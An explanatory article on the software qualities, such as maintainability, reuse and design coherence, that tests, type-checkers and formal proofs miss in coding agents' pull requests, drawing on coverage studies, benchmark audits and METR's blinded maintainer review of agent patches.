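# Software qualities that automatic checks miss, and how to oversee coding agents for them

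## How an agent's code change is checked before it is accepted

A coding agent is a language model that reads a codebase, edits files and runs tools on its own to complete a software task. Like most human programmers, it submits its work as a pull request, a set of proposed code changes that must be checked and approved before joining the main codebase. Some of the checks are mechanical, meaning that a fixed program, such as a test, type-checker or linter, gives a pass or a fail without judgement. A maintainer, a person responsible for the codebase, does the rest of the checking and decides which pull requests to accept. Mechanical checks take little effort to run and are good at showing that code behaves as somebody specified. They show much less about whether the code will be easy to change next year, whether it fits the habits of the code around it, or whether the overall design is still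 coherent. Programmers have always faced this limitation and have partly made up for it by reading each other's work, which gets harder when agents produce code faster than people can read it.

### From task to merge

For example, a developer at an online shop might ask an agent to let customers type a discount code at checkout, with expired codes having no effect. The agent finds the checkout module, writes a function that takes an order total and a code and returns a new total, and edits the checkout page to call it. Agents typically run the project's checks as they work and revise the code until all the checks pass. The agent then opens a pull request, and a server runs the checks again on a clean copy of the code, a practice called continuous integration.

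In languages such as Java or Rust, the compiler makes the first check. It translates source code into instructions for a machine and rejects code that breaks the language's grammar. It also checks types. A type is a kind of value, such as a number, a date or a piece of text, and a type-checker compares how the code uses each value with the type that the programmer declared or the checker inferred. If the discount function expects a number and the checkout page passes it a piece of text, the check fails. Python doesn't check types this way before running code, so many Python teams add a separate type-checker. Because a type-checker analyzes the source without running it, a pass rules out this kind of mix-up for every input a customer could type, provided the code avoids the features that most type systems offer for bypassing the check. The checker would still accept a function that adds the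 discount instead of subtracting it, because both results are numbers.

A linter checks source code against a list of patterns, such as an unused variable, a name in the wrong style, or a comparison that programmers often get wrong. A pass means that the linter found none of the listed patterns. It misses any bad habit that nobody has written a pattern for.

A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. For example, a discount function given a total of 100 and a ten per cent code should return 90. Passing tests show only that the code behaved as expected on the inputs tested, and even that depends on the assertion, the line in a test that states what must hold. *Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) sorts the assertions in Python test files into weak and strong. An assertion that the result equals 90 is strong. One that only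 requires a result to exist is weak, since the discount function could return 9,000 and still satisfy it.

The test files came from AIDev, a large public collection of pull requests. In these files, 85.37% of agents' assertions were strong, close to the 88.1% for humans. Agents tested a wider range of edge cases, such as empty lists and missing values. They also used more of the constructs that can make a test flaky, meaning that it passes on one run and fails on the next with no change to the code. These measures are based largely on the structure of the test files, so they describe how the tests are written more than which bugs the tests would catch.

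Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark that gives models tasks from the history of real software projects and grades them with hidden tests. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some had tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. Others had tests that enforced details the task description never mentioned, so working solutions failed. According to OpenAI, these tests were too strict because developers had written them to validate one specific change and never meant them as a standard for every possible solution. The same is true of most tests included in a pull request.

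Once the mechanical checks pass, a maintainer reads the diff, the line-by-line record of what the change adds and removes. The maintainer compares it with the task, the surrounding code, and a sense of the project's direction that may not be written down anywhere. Maintainers would reject a good share of the agent code that passes its tests. Approval shows that an informed person was willing to take the code on. The merge then adds the change to the main codebase, where other people and agents start to build on it.

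### What a proof adds

A formal proof shows that code satisfies a property on every input, while a test checks only the inputs it runs. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, describes verification as making "forall" claims and testing as making "exists" claims. The programmer writes the property as a logical formula, called the specification. For the shop, the property might be that the price is never negative, whatever total and code are entered. It matters little who writes the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, pointed out that even if a language model produces nonsense, a small proof checker, itself verified, will reject an invalid proof and force the agent to try again.

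Until recently, proofs were impractical for nearly all ordinary software because they took experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presented machine-checked proofs of security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The company's model Claude wrote the proofs in a collaboration with the startup Theorem. The project started from existing fuzz tests, which are programs that feed a library generated inputs to try to make it crash. It restated the expected outcome of each test as a formal property, Claude wrote a proof, and the core of the Rocq proof assistant checked it. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the proofs ran to about 180 million lines, and Claude found and patched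 hundreds of bugs in the process that fuzzing had missed.

Mechanical checking can now establish a lot about a program, but it has limits. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs covering 239 entry points into the libraries. They show that for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. This holds for a single-threaded program with a fixed memory budget, inside a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. The libraries could still have other bugs. For example, an image library could return every picture upside down without crashing, and the proof would still hold. Such errors are logic bugs, cases where software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026)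 notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

Proofs can establish more than the absence of crashes if somebody supplies a fuller specification. In the same project, OpenNET reported, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format matches the format's published standard. In *AlphaProof Code*, Google's Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of the code behind the Signal messaging protocol. Their agents generated about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specification and machine model. Nobody has to read the proofs, but people do have to check the specification and machine model, because the proofs will still pass if those lines misdescribe the processor or leave out something Signal ought to guarantee. Compression formats and security protocols are also favourable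 cases, because experts had already worked out in detail what the code should do, whereas a typical pull request starts from a one-paragraph description.

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a verifier's approval can differ from what a user wanted. The study reran an earlier system that generates programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, with Claude Opus 4.7. On HumanEval, a set of small programming problems, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition (a statement of what must be true of the result) that referred to a named specification, and 94.7% had no postcondition at all. A postcondition can be meaningful without naming a separate specification, so the 1.9% figure does not show that the other proofs were empty. The example in the earlier system's prompt also had no postcondition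 to imitate. Even so, the 99.1% figure alone would give a badly mistaken impression of what the verifier had established.

A postcondition can also be present but too weak. In one example from Vempaty and colleagues, a program is supposed to return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only a result of zero or more. Given 5, 3 and 7, the program returns 0, and the verifier accepts it. The same group also built a system that rejects any proof without a link to a named specification, but 11.48% and 14.82% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests on two sets of Rust problems. For this sort of reason, Keles would like people to stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and instead name the properties they verified and everything the proof assumes.

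### How thin the ordinary checks are

Few pull requests are checked this thoroughly. Most are checked only with the project's tests, which often don't run the new code. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,882 pull requests from the AIDev dataset, written by Codex, Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code and Devin. Of those that changed anything besides test files, 49.6% also changed tests. The rest relied entirely on the project's existing tests.

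To see how much those existing tests were worth, the researchers took merged pull requests from the projects they could build, 213 in Java and 1,664 in Python. They stripped out any test changes the agent had made, ran each project's whole test suite, and recorded which of the lines added by the agent the tests executed. The measure, diff coverage, is a simple ratio:

diff coverage = covered lines / (covered lines + missed lines)

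Existing tests covered 61.5% of the changed executable lines in Java and 27.0% in Python. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, these tests executed none of the changed lines. Such a pull request can pass every existing test with almost any code in those lines, as long as it doesn't change the old behaviour.

In pull requests that included test changes, the agents' tests raised average coverage from 70.5% to 86.1% in Java and from 24.8% to 34.5% in Python, but most of these pull requests saw no gain. In Java that was often harmless, because existing tests already covered every changed line in 42.2% of the cases without a gain. In Python, 74.8% of the cases without a gain had added tests that exercised some other part of the code. Coverage was weakest for error handling, the code that runs when something goes wrong. Tests missed 81.0% of such lines in Python and 86.0% in Java, though the Java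 figure is based on only 43 lines. In the shop's pull request, this would be the branch that deals with a garbled code.

These numbers are tentative. The Java results come from ten projects, which are smaller than is typical of the collection. The study identifies agents by product, and it predates the models of autumn 2026, which may well write better tests. A stronger model would not by itself raise the figures for existing tests, though, since those depend on what each project had before the agent was used. If anything, coverage overstates how well the tests check the code, because a line counts as covered once a test has executed it, even if the test's only assertion is that some result came back.

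### Internal quality, and what oversight means

Better tests would close much of this gap, and agents can write them. But even if strong tests covered every line of the discount function and customers always got the right price, that would show only external quality, which is what users see when the software runs. Internal quality is what later developers find when they read the source code. For example, the agent may have written its own rule for deciding when a date has passed, although the billing module already had one. Customers wouldn't notice the duplicate. But if the shop later decided that offers should end at midnight local time and a developer changed only the rule in billing, discount codes would still expire at the old time.

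Many of the qualities that automatic checks miss fall under maintainability, which the international standard for software product quality, ISO/IEC 25010, defines as the degree of effectiveness and efficiency with which the intended maintainers can modify the product. Maintainability includes modularity (whether a change to one part leaves the others mostly alone), reusability, analysability (how easily people can trace a fault or foresee the effects of a change), modifiability and testability. It is hard to check automatically because its definition refers to particular people and to changes that nobody has asked for yet. In *What TLA+ can and can't check*, an article about a widely used specification language, Wayne (2026) writes that no formal method can check a property that people cannot express as a logical formula. Wayne's example is an app that recognises birds. "The next developer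 will find this easy to change" looks like the same sort of property, although parts of it may be expressible as a formula.

Overseeing agents' code requires both finding out whether accepted code is good enough and being able to act on the answer. A team that measures the decline of its codebase every month has only the first if it can't refuse a change, send it back or pay for repairs. A maintainer who can block any merge but has forty pull requests to read in a morning has the authority to act but not enough information. For external quality, the pipeline provides both, at least for behavior the tests cover, because a failing test identifies a fault and the server can stop the merge. For internal quality, most projects rely on a maintainer to read the diff.

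## The qualities that tests and type-checkers miss, and why

A maintainer who reads a diff for internal quality looks for several things at once. The constructed code example below makes them easier to tell apart.

### A constructed example: the refund function

The online shop has one function for rounding money, `round_money`, which all its pricing code calls. The team's convention is that a function raises an exception when it gets input it can't use. An exception is an error signal that travels up through the calling code until something handles it, and unexpected ones end up in a log that the staff watch. A developer asks an agent to add refunds for single items from discounted orders, and the agent writes the second function below.

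```python
# existing helper
def round_money(amount: Decimal) -> Decimal:
    return amount.quantize(Decimal("0.01"), ROUND_HALF_UP)

# the agent's addition
def refund_for(price: Decimal, rate: Decimal) -> Decimal | None:
    if not 0 <= rate <= 1:
        return None
    return (price * (1 - rate)).quantize(Decimal("0.01"), ROUND_HALF_UP)
```

Both functions round to the nearest cent, with half a cent rounded up. If the discount rate is outside the range 0 to 1, `refund_for` returns `None`, Python's marker for "no value". The declared return type includes `None`, so the type-checker accepts this and requires the calling code to handle that case, which the agent's code does by skipping the refund. The agent adds a test that an item priced at 19.90 with 15% off gives a refund of 16.92. The test passes, and it would also have passed if the agent had called `round_money`.

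A year later the shop starts rounding all prices to the nearest five cents. A developer edits `round_money`, updates its tests and sees every check pass. The same item now costs 16.90 at checkout, but its refund is still 16.92. If the payment provider refuses refunds larger than the payment, the refund fails. If it allows them, the shop loses two cents each time and its accounts stop matching. The agent's test still checks for 16.92, so a developer who finds and corrects the inline rounding will see that test fail and have to work out whether somebody chose 16.92 on purpose.

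Returning `None` causes a separate problem. Suppose an import from an old system stores some discount rates as 15 instead of 0.15. A function that followed the convention would raise an exception, and the staff would see it in the log. `refund_for` returns `None` instead, so the customer gets no refund, and the shop finds out when people complain.

### Eight qualities

The agent's change in the example reduced maintainability, the ease of changing code later, because a new rounding rule now requires edits in two places instead of one. The nearest mechanical check is a limit on a static metric, a number that a program computes from source code without running it, such as the count of branches in a function. `refund_for` has a single branch and would pass any sensible limit. The extra edit is needed because the rule now has a second copy, which the branch count doesn't reflect.

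Readability is how quickly and correctly a person can work out what code does from its text, and much of it depends on names. `rate` is a legal name, but if the rest of the shop's code uses it for sales tax, a reader may think that `refund_for` takes the tax off a price. Linters can require names to be in lower case or to have a minimum length. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (Burke, 2026) describes a tool that also warns about names one or two characters apart, since one may be a typo. None of these checks catches a name that is spelled correctly but misleading, like `rate`.

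Idiomatic consistency is how far code follows the habits of its language and of the codebase around it. The shop's payment code might log every payment with its order number, while the new refund code logs nothing. Linters and formatters enforce habits shared across a language community and any rules a project has configured, but the project may have no rule about which events to log. In *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?*, Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) compared 4,550 agent pull requests in 81 open-source repositories with human practice. Agents changed logging less often than humans in 58.4% of the repositories, though when they did change it, they logged more densely. This shows a difference in habit but doesn't establish whose logs were more useful.

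Reuse means calling what the codebase already has instead of writing it again. The closest automatic check is a clone detector, which searches for repeated passages. It works well on copied text but poorly on Type-4 clones, which do the same job with different code. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, expected language models to produce mostly Type-4 clones. They used a model to represent each function's meaning as a list of numbers, compared every new function in a pull request with every existing one, and kept the highest similarity. Across 617 pull requests to one Python project, the average was 0.2867 for agents and 0.1532 for humans. An exact match scores 1, so the typical agent pull request did not duplicate an existing function, but agents came closer to doing so than humans.

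Duplication also builds up. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 75 chains of five tasks in Python libraries, where each task built on the agent's own earlier code. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash, Qwen3.7-plus and GLM-5.3. The share of chains containing a reimplementation of existing code rose from 13.8% after the first task to 50.8% after the fifth, while the share of tests passed barely changed. The duplication figure is cumulative, so it cannot fall, but duplicates in a codebase also accumulate unless somebody removes them.

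An abstraction is a function, class or module that lets the rest of the code ignore some detail. It fits when its boundaries match what varies in the problem and what stays the same. One task in *Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that covers nine dimensions of maintainability, requires an `add` function that supports more and more types of number. Of 23 configurations of models and tools, 17 wrote a separate copy of the function for each type, though one generic version would have handled them all. Both solutions pass the tests. The closest thing to a general check is a limit on function length or repeated lines, and four one-line functions easily pass that. The copies would have done little harm if no more types had been added, but Zhu and colleagues had designed the task and knew more were coming, so they could write a check for it.

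Consistent error handling means handling failures in the way, and at the layer, that the project has settled on. *OmniCode* (2026), another benchmark for coding agents, calls for code that handles expected failures "at the correct layer" and doesn't swallow unexpected ones by catching and discarding them. *AIRA* (2026), a framework for auditing AI-written code, reports that engineers who use AI coding tools heavily keep meeting code that compiles and passes its tests but silently continues in a degraded state when something fails. A linter can flag an empty exception handler, and the type-checker made the agent handle `None`, but neither can determine which layer of the shop should deal with a bad discount rate. Some codebases return `None` for bad input, and the agent's version would have been consistent there.

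Design coherence is how far the parts of a system follow one set of ideas about what belongs where. Suppose the shop records the progress of each order as a single status, such as paid or shipped, and an agent adds a separate yes-or-no field for "refunded". The code works, but every feature that deals with orders now has to check both the status and the new field. A structural check, which automatically enforces rules about how code is organised, can stop the checkout page from importing the database module, but it has no rule against adding a field.

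Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's System/360 computers, called this quality conceptual integrity. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks (1975) described it as "the most important consideration in system design" and said he would rather leave out a good feature than add one that didn't fit. He meant mainly the design that users see, but neglecting conceptual integrity also made the code expensive to change. For the operating system OS/360, ten architects could have written the external specifications in ten months. The schedule allowed seven, so Brooks gave the job to a team of 150 programmers. They still finished three months late, and he estimated that the lack of conceptual integrity added a year to debugging. This is one manager's estimate about one project, but developers still take the idea seriously. Fowler (2026), in *Mythical Man Month*, calls it perhaps the book's most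 enduring lesson.

A recorded rationale is a written account of why the code is as it is, kept where the next person to change it will find it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, describe what happened without one in Django, a Python web framework. An early patch for a duplication bug added a call to `distinct()`, passed all the tests and was merged. Developers later removed it because it failed to handle the duplicates on PostgreSQL, one of the databases Django supports. The bug stayed open for nearly ten years, until reviewers compared three solutions and chose one other than `distinct()`. When Yu and colleagues gave the issue to an agent running Gemini 3 Pro, it used `distinct()` again and passed every test in the benchmark. The reason to avoid `distinct()` was in old review discussions, outside the code and its tests. Linters can require a comment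 on every function, but they accept one that merely repeats the function's name.

| Quality | Example of a fault | Nearest mechanical check | What the check misses | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability | Two places to edit when one rule changes | Limit on branches or length | The cost of a particular future change | Changes not yet requested |
| Readability and naming | `rate` means tax elsewhere | Naming-style rules | Misleading names | Experts disagree on the standard |
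| Idiomatic consistency | Refunds leave no log entry | Linter, formatter | Habits nobody configured | Local convention |
| Reuse of existing code | Rounding written inline | Clone detector | Same job in different words | The whole system |
| Fit of abstractions | One copy of `add` per number type | Limits on size or repetition | Whether the boundaries match what will vary | Changes not yet requested |
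| Consistent error handling | `None` where the project raises exceptions | Ban on empty handlers; type-checker | Which layer should handle the failure | Local convention |
| Design coherence | A second way to record order status | Rules on which modules may import which | Clashing ideas within permitted imports | The whole system |
| Recorded rationale | No note on why `distinct()` fails | Required comments | Whether the comment gives the real reason | Unwritten intent |

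Passing the tests is a poor guide to most of these qualities. Yu and colleagues linked 495 issues from six projects to 1,787 design constraints drawn from review discussions, and had three language models vote on whether agents' patches satisfied them. In most settings they found no significant association between passing the tests and satisfying the constraints. The models' verdicts matched those of human experts in 80.8% of a sample. Errors at that rate would weaken the measured association, so the true one may be somewhat stronger, but it would have to be much stronger before a team could rely on passing tests as a sign that a patch satisfies the constraints.

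### Five obstacles to a mechanical check

Like maintainability, the fit of abstractions depends on changes that nobody has requested yet. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) showed this with a small indexing program. The program repeatedly moves the first word of each line of text to the end, then lists every resulting version of every line alphabetically. One design had a module for each processing step. In the other, each module hid a design decision from the rest, such as how to store the lines. Parnas then considered decisions that were likely to change. A new input format affected one module in either design. A new way of packing characters into memory affected every module in the step-by-step design but only one in the other.

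Parnas therefore advised programmers to start by listing the difficult design decisions and the ones likely to change, and to hide each in its own module. `round_money` hides the shop's rounding rule until `refund_for` repeats it. A program can check whether a module hides a given decision, but someone first has to predict which decisions will change. The agent's shortcut would have caused no problems if the shop had never changed its rounding.

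Tests and type-checkers miss problems with idiomatic consistency and error handling because these qualities depend on local convention. The same line can be right in one repository and wrong in another, so no toolmaker can supply a ready-made check. This is the easiest of the five obstacles to overcome, because a team can often write a convention down and have a program enforce it. But the team first has to notice the convention, and many conventions appear in writing only when a reviewer objects to a breach. In the review threads that Yu and colleagues mined, comments often mixed several design concerns, and discussion of one concern could be scattered over several pull requests.

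Reuse and design coherence depend on the whole system. The diff for `refund_for` looks fine to anyone who doesn't know about `round_money`. Clone detectors and structural checks read the entire codebase, but to judge reuse, a tool would also have to recognise any existing function that serves the same purpose, however it was written. It would need to know the ideas the system follows to judge coherence, and those may not be in any one file.

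A program can find a missing comment, but it can't check whether an existing comment gives the right rationale for the code if the real reason isn't recorded anywhere. For example, the number 16.92 in the agent's test could be a business rule or an accident, and the test would read the same either way.

Experienced developers disagree about what makes code readable. Some find one long function easier to follow than six short ones, and others find the reverse. Brooks described a similar disagreement about whole operating systems. The builders of OS/360 thought it was the finest ever because it did the most, while the builders of a time-sharing system for the PDP-10 computer thought theirs was the finest because it was simple. An automatic check can enforce one group's preference, but passing it won't convince the other group that the code is good.

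Most of the qualities involve more than one of these obstacles. For example, experts also disagree about maintainability, and much of a system's coherence depends on intentions that nobody recorded.

### Why undecidability is a different problem

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits what programs can determine about other programs, but it probably doesn't fully explain why tests and type-checkers miss some qualities. The theorem concerns properties of a program's behaviour, meaning what it computes from its inputs. "Never returns a negative price" is one example. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no checking program can give the right answer for every program.

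The proof shows that such a checker would also solve the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program ever finishes. Suppose some program G has the property being checked and a program that never finishes lacks it. (If a program that never finishes has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.) To find out whether a program P finishes, we can build a new program that first runs P and then does whatever G does. If P finishes, the new program behaves exactly like G and has the property, but if P runs forever, the new program never reaches G and lacks the property. Running an always-correct checker on the new program would therefore determine whether P finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that for every P.

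Properties like these can at least be stated exactly. The theorem rules out any single method that works for all programs, but people and agents can still prove properties of particular programs, as Claude did for 123 libraries. Type-checkers work within this limit by rejecting some programs that would have run correctly.

Internal quality isn't a property of a program's behaviour. Parnas pointed out that the two indexing programs could conceivably be identical once assembled into machine instructions, yet very different to change. Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties of source text, and many of those are trivial to check, such as whether `refund_for` calls `round_money`. But we lack an exact statement of what to look for. An oracle that could answer every question about what programs compute could confirm that, until the rule changed, the agent's inline rounding matched `round_money`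 on every input. It couldn't determine whether the two ought to change together. They should if refunds have to equal payments, but if a law fixed the rounding of refunds separately, sharing one function would be a mistake.

Undecidability is also permanent, whereas a team can reduce some of the five obstacles by writing down its conventions and its reasons.

### Can documents carry a design?

Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main product of programming is a theory in the programmers' minds, and that the code and documentation are by-products that can never fully convey it. By "theory" he meant, following the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, knowledge that lets a person do something well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Programmers who have the theory of a program can relate each part of it to the world outside, give a reason for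 each part, and see how a new demand resembles something the program already does. Naur held that nobody can reduce this sense of resemblance to rules, just as nobody can list the criteria by which they recognise a face or a tune. A programmer can usually make a given change in many correct ways, but only some of them fit the theory, and only someone who has the theory can make sense of the difference.

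Naur's main evidence was a compiler that group A had written and group B wanted to extend for a larger language and a different computer. Group B had the annotated source code, extensive written discussion of its design, and personal advice from group A. Even so, in several major cases the group proposed additions that would have destroyed the power and simplicity of the compiler's structure. Group A spotted these at once and offered simple solutions within the existing design. Other programmers later took over the compiler without group A's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless. Naur concluded that rebuilding a program's theory from its documentation alone is "strictly impossible".

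The compiler example supports a weaker conclusion. Group A's documentation discussed at length the facilities that group B failed to use, so group A had written down at least part of the theory, and group B had that documentation but didn't apply it. The argument from faces and tunes also doesn't show that only people can hold such knowledge, since software now recognises both without anyone having listed the criteria.

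The opposing view, that good prose can convey a program's theory, goes back to the computer scientist Donald Knuth. In his literate programming, the programmer writes an essay with code embedded in it. Burke has built a modern version for people and agents to share, but has left experiments with it for later. Brooks took a position between the two views, calling a written manual necessary but not sufficient. On System/360, the architects supplemented the manual with weekly half-day conferences. They also logged the questions that implementers asked by telephone and circulated the answers in writing every week.

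A coding agent starts each session with no memory of the project and has only text to go on, so many teams keep a context file, a set of notes that the agent loads at the start. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) compared such files from 3,346 open-source projects with the code. An estimated 2.2% of the notes' statements about files and folders were wrong, but the notes were less reliable on design. Of 184 rules about which parts may import which, the code already broke 33 on the day they were written. Such a rule may accurately record what the team intends, which is useful, but the agent also learns from the surrounding code, which contradicts the rule.

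Whether the notes help depends on what researchers measure. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) found no significant gain in the share of tasks solved, while costs rose by over 20%. Its agents ran on Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two smaller models. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) detected no gain in correctness on three Python repositories. But both studies judged correctness by tests, so they don't show whether the code fitted the design any better.

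Ma and colleagues measured how often agents reuse their own earlier functions, which is closer to design. Using Qwen3.7-plus, they varied the information in the task description about those functions. With no information, the agent called 30.0% of the earlier functions that it should have reused. A short list of their names, inputs and behaviour raised this to 67.8%, whereas the complete source code gave 29.2%. Only the list came with encouragement to reuse, which may explain part of the gain. Reuse with the list fell from 82.9% on the second task to 58.9% on the fifth, and agents given the list read and reused less of the library code that it left out. Like group B, the agents often had the relevant text in front of them and built something else. In the main experiment, they opened nearly all of their own earlier functions but didn't use 14% to 33% of the ones they needed.

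Studies also conflict on whether agents follow the notes. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents generally followed instructions in context files. Ouatiti and colleagues found that agents failed to comply with 67% of constructive requests about logging, although few of the projects' instructions covered logging. When Yu and colleagues gave agents the design constraints relevant to each issue, violations fell by at most 6.35 percentage points, and more than 30% remained.

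Documents can thus carry some of a design, contrary to Naur's strongest statements, but neither people nor machines reliably act on what they read. The notes also tend to omit the justification, which is a large part of what Naur meant by theory. Ghimire and Damian cite a census of popular GitHub repositories in which 74% of the directives to agents gave no reason. An instruction to use `round_money` for all prices would have prevented the refund bug only if the agent had counted a refund as a price. If the note had included the reason, that a refund must equal what the customer paid, the agent could have applied it to a case the writer hadn't foreseen.

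## What expert reviewers reject in code that passes its tests

Even if a team can't document its whole design, it still has people who know the code. Their judgement is the closest thing to a right answer on qualities such as reuse and design coherence, and researchers score most other methods against it. That makes it important to know what experts reject in working code and how often two of them would agree.

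### A blinded review by maintainers

The most careful measurement is a study published in March 2026 by Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The researchers compared test results with maintainers' verdicts on the same code. They used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues, mostly bug reports, from 12 open-source Python projects. Like SWE-Bench Pro, it uses hidden tests to grade agents' patches to old versions of the code.

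The researchers recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool). The maintainers reviewed 296 agent patches for 95 issues. Five models wrote the patches: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The main results come from the 265 patches that had passed the tests. The researchers counted patches that failed the tests as rejected, and used the other 31 reviews to check that assumption. Those reviews covered 27 issues, and only one of those issues had a valid patch that failed the tests.

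The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and didn't know whether a person or a model had written a patch. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave the main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the patch was to one they would merge. The researchers asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had prompted the agents to write proper ones.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches, mixed in with the agents' patches, that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. They rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to mergeable, so roughly half of the ones they rejected came close.

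### Adjusting for strict reviewers

If maintainers turn away a third of the code that their own projects once accepted, an agent's raw acceptance rate makes it look worse than it is. METR's researchers therefore divided by the human rate:

adjusted rate = acceptance rate for agents / acceptance rate for human patches

An agent with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 34 / 68, or 50%. The test score needs no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests. On average, maintainers' acceptance was 34.9 percentage points below the test score before adjustment and 24.2 points below it after. These gaps imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58% of issues and satisfied the maintainers on about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. METR's summary is that maintainers refuse roughly half of the patches that pass. The percentages calculated here put that share at a little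 over 40% with the adjustment and about 60% without it.

The 68% baseline comes from only 47 human patches, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%. The study's published intervals leave out this uncertainty. Putting those two values into the formula gives an average gap of 15 to 29 points, so the gap is real, but its size depends a good deal on the baseline.

Dividing by 68% also assumes that reviewers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. Suppose instead that every human patch was good and that reviewers accept one bad patch in ten. If reviewers accepted 34% of an agent's patches, the share that were good would then be (34 − 10) / (68 − 10), or 41%. Nobody measured how often these four maintainers accept bad patches, but the rate is unlikely to be zero. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reports that 9 of 30 agent-written fixes for slow code, all already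 merged by projects, gave no significant speed-up or made the program slower on its main workload.

Counts of merged agent pull requests mostly don't record an expert's opinion, though they are much easier to collect than expert reviews. Of the 2,019 pull requests sampled for *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026), 95% were merged by their own authors, and 90% had no approval from any other account. Merged code can also need fixing later. Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 merged agent pull requests and 5,044 human ones from the same projects, and found that the agents' merges had 1.62 times the odds of needing a later fix.

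### Many of the rejected patches didn't work

METR's maintainers chose among three main reasons when they rejected a patch. "Core functionality" meant the patch didn't resolve the issue or had bugs. "Breaks other code" meant it damaged something unrelated. "Code quality" covered verbose code and departures from the project's standards. All of these patches had passed the tests, but "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections were for basic functional errors, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

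So only part of the gap reflects internal quality, because some of it comes from thin tests and would close with better ones. But each rejection had only one main reason, so a patch with both a bug and clumsy structure was probably counted under the bug. The breakdown therefore likely understates how common quality problems were.

The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional faults among its passing patches. Maintainers accepted hardly any more patches from Opus 4 than from 3.7 Sonnet, but many patches that would earlier have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on quality. Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was well behind the Anthropic models.

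Even functional faults can take judgement to identify. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) starts from patches to Django that all pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The researchers picked 60 that failed stricter tests and 30 that passed them, then reviewed the labels those tests had assigned. They found that 11 of the 90 labels were wrong. Eight of the 60 patches that failed the stricter tests were correct. For seven of them, the test required a detail that the issue never specified, such as the name of a helper function, and for the eighth the test was broken. Three of the 30 patches that passed were wrong because they mishandled an input that no test covered.

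METR's *Research Update* (August 2025), an earlier and smaller comparison, examined quality more closely. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. The researchers, who were not maintainers of either project, then checked 15 of the patches for five kinds of fault and judged that none could be merged as it stood.

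Four of those 15 patches had passed the tests, but one still had its core function wrong. All four lacked adequate tests, three had poor documentation, three had formatting, linting or typing problems, and two had other faults, such as brittle or hard-to-read code. The patches that failed the tests had non-functional faults at broadly similar rates, although four passing patches are far too few for a firm comparison. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch mergeable, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on the whole task.

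Finding some of these faults hardly takes an expert. A linter or type-checker finds the formatting and typing problems in seconds, and an agent that ran the project's own checks could fix them before anyone reviewed the code. Telling an agent to write documentation is also easy. The brittle code is harder to deal with, because no one can turn "less brittle" into a command for the agent to run.

### Limits of the study, and newer models

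The 2026 agents had a single attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually get comments and revise. The results therefore don't show that the agents were incapable of satisfying the maintainers, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers couldn't run tests or linters because continuous integration no longer worked on such old versions of the code. They knew the patches had passed an automated grader, and they may have recognised some of the human patches, which are public.

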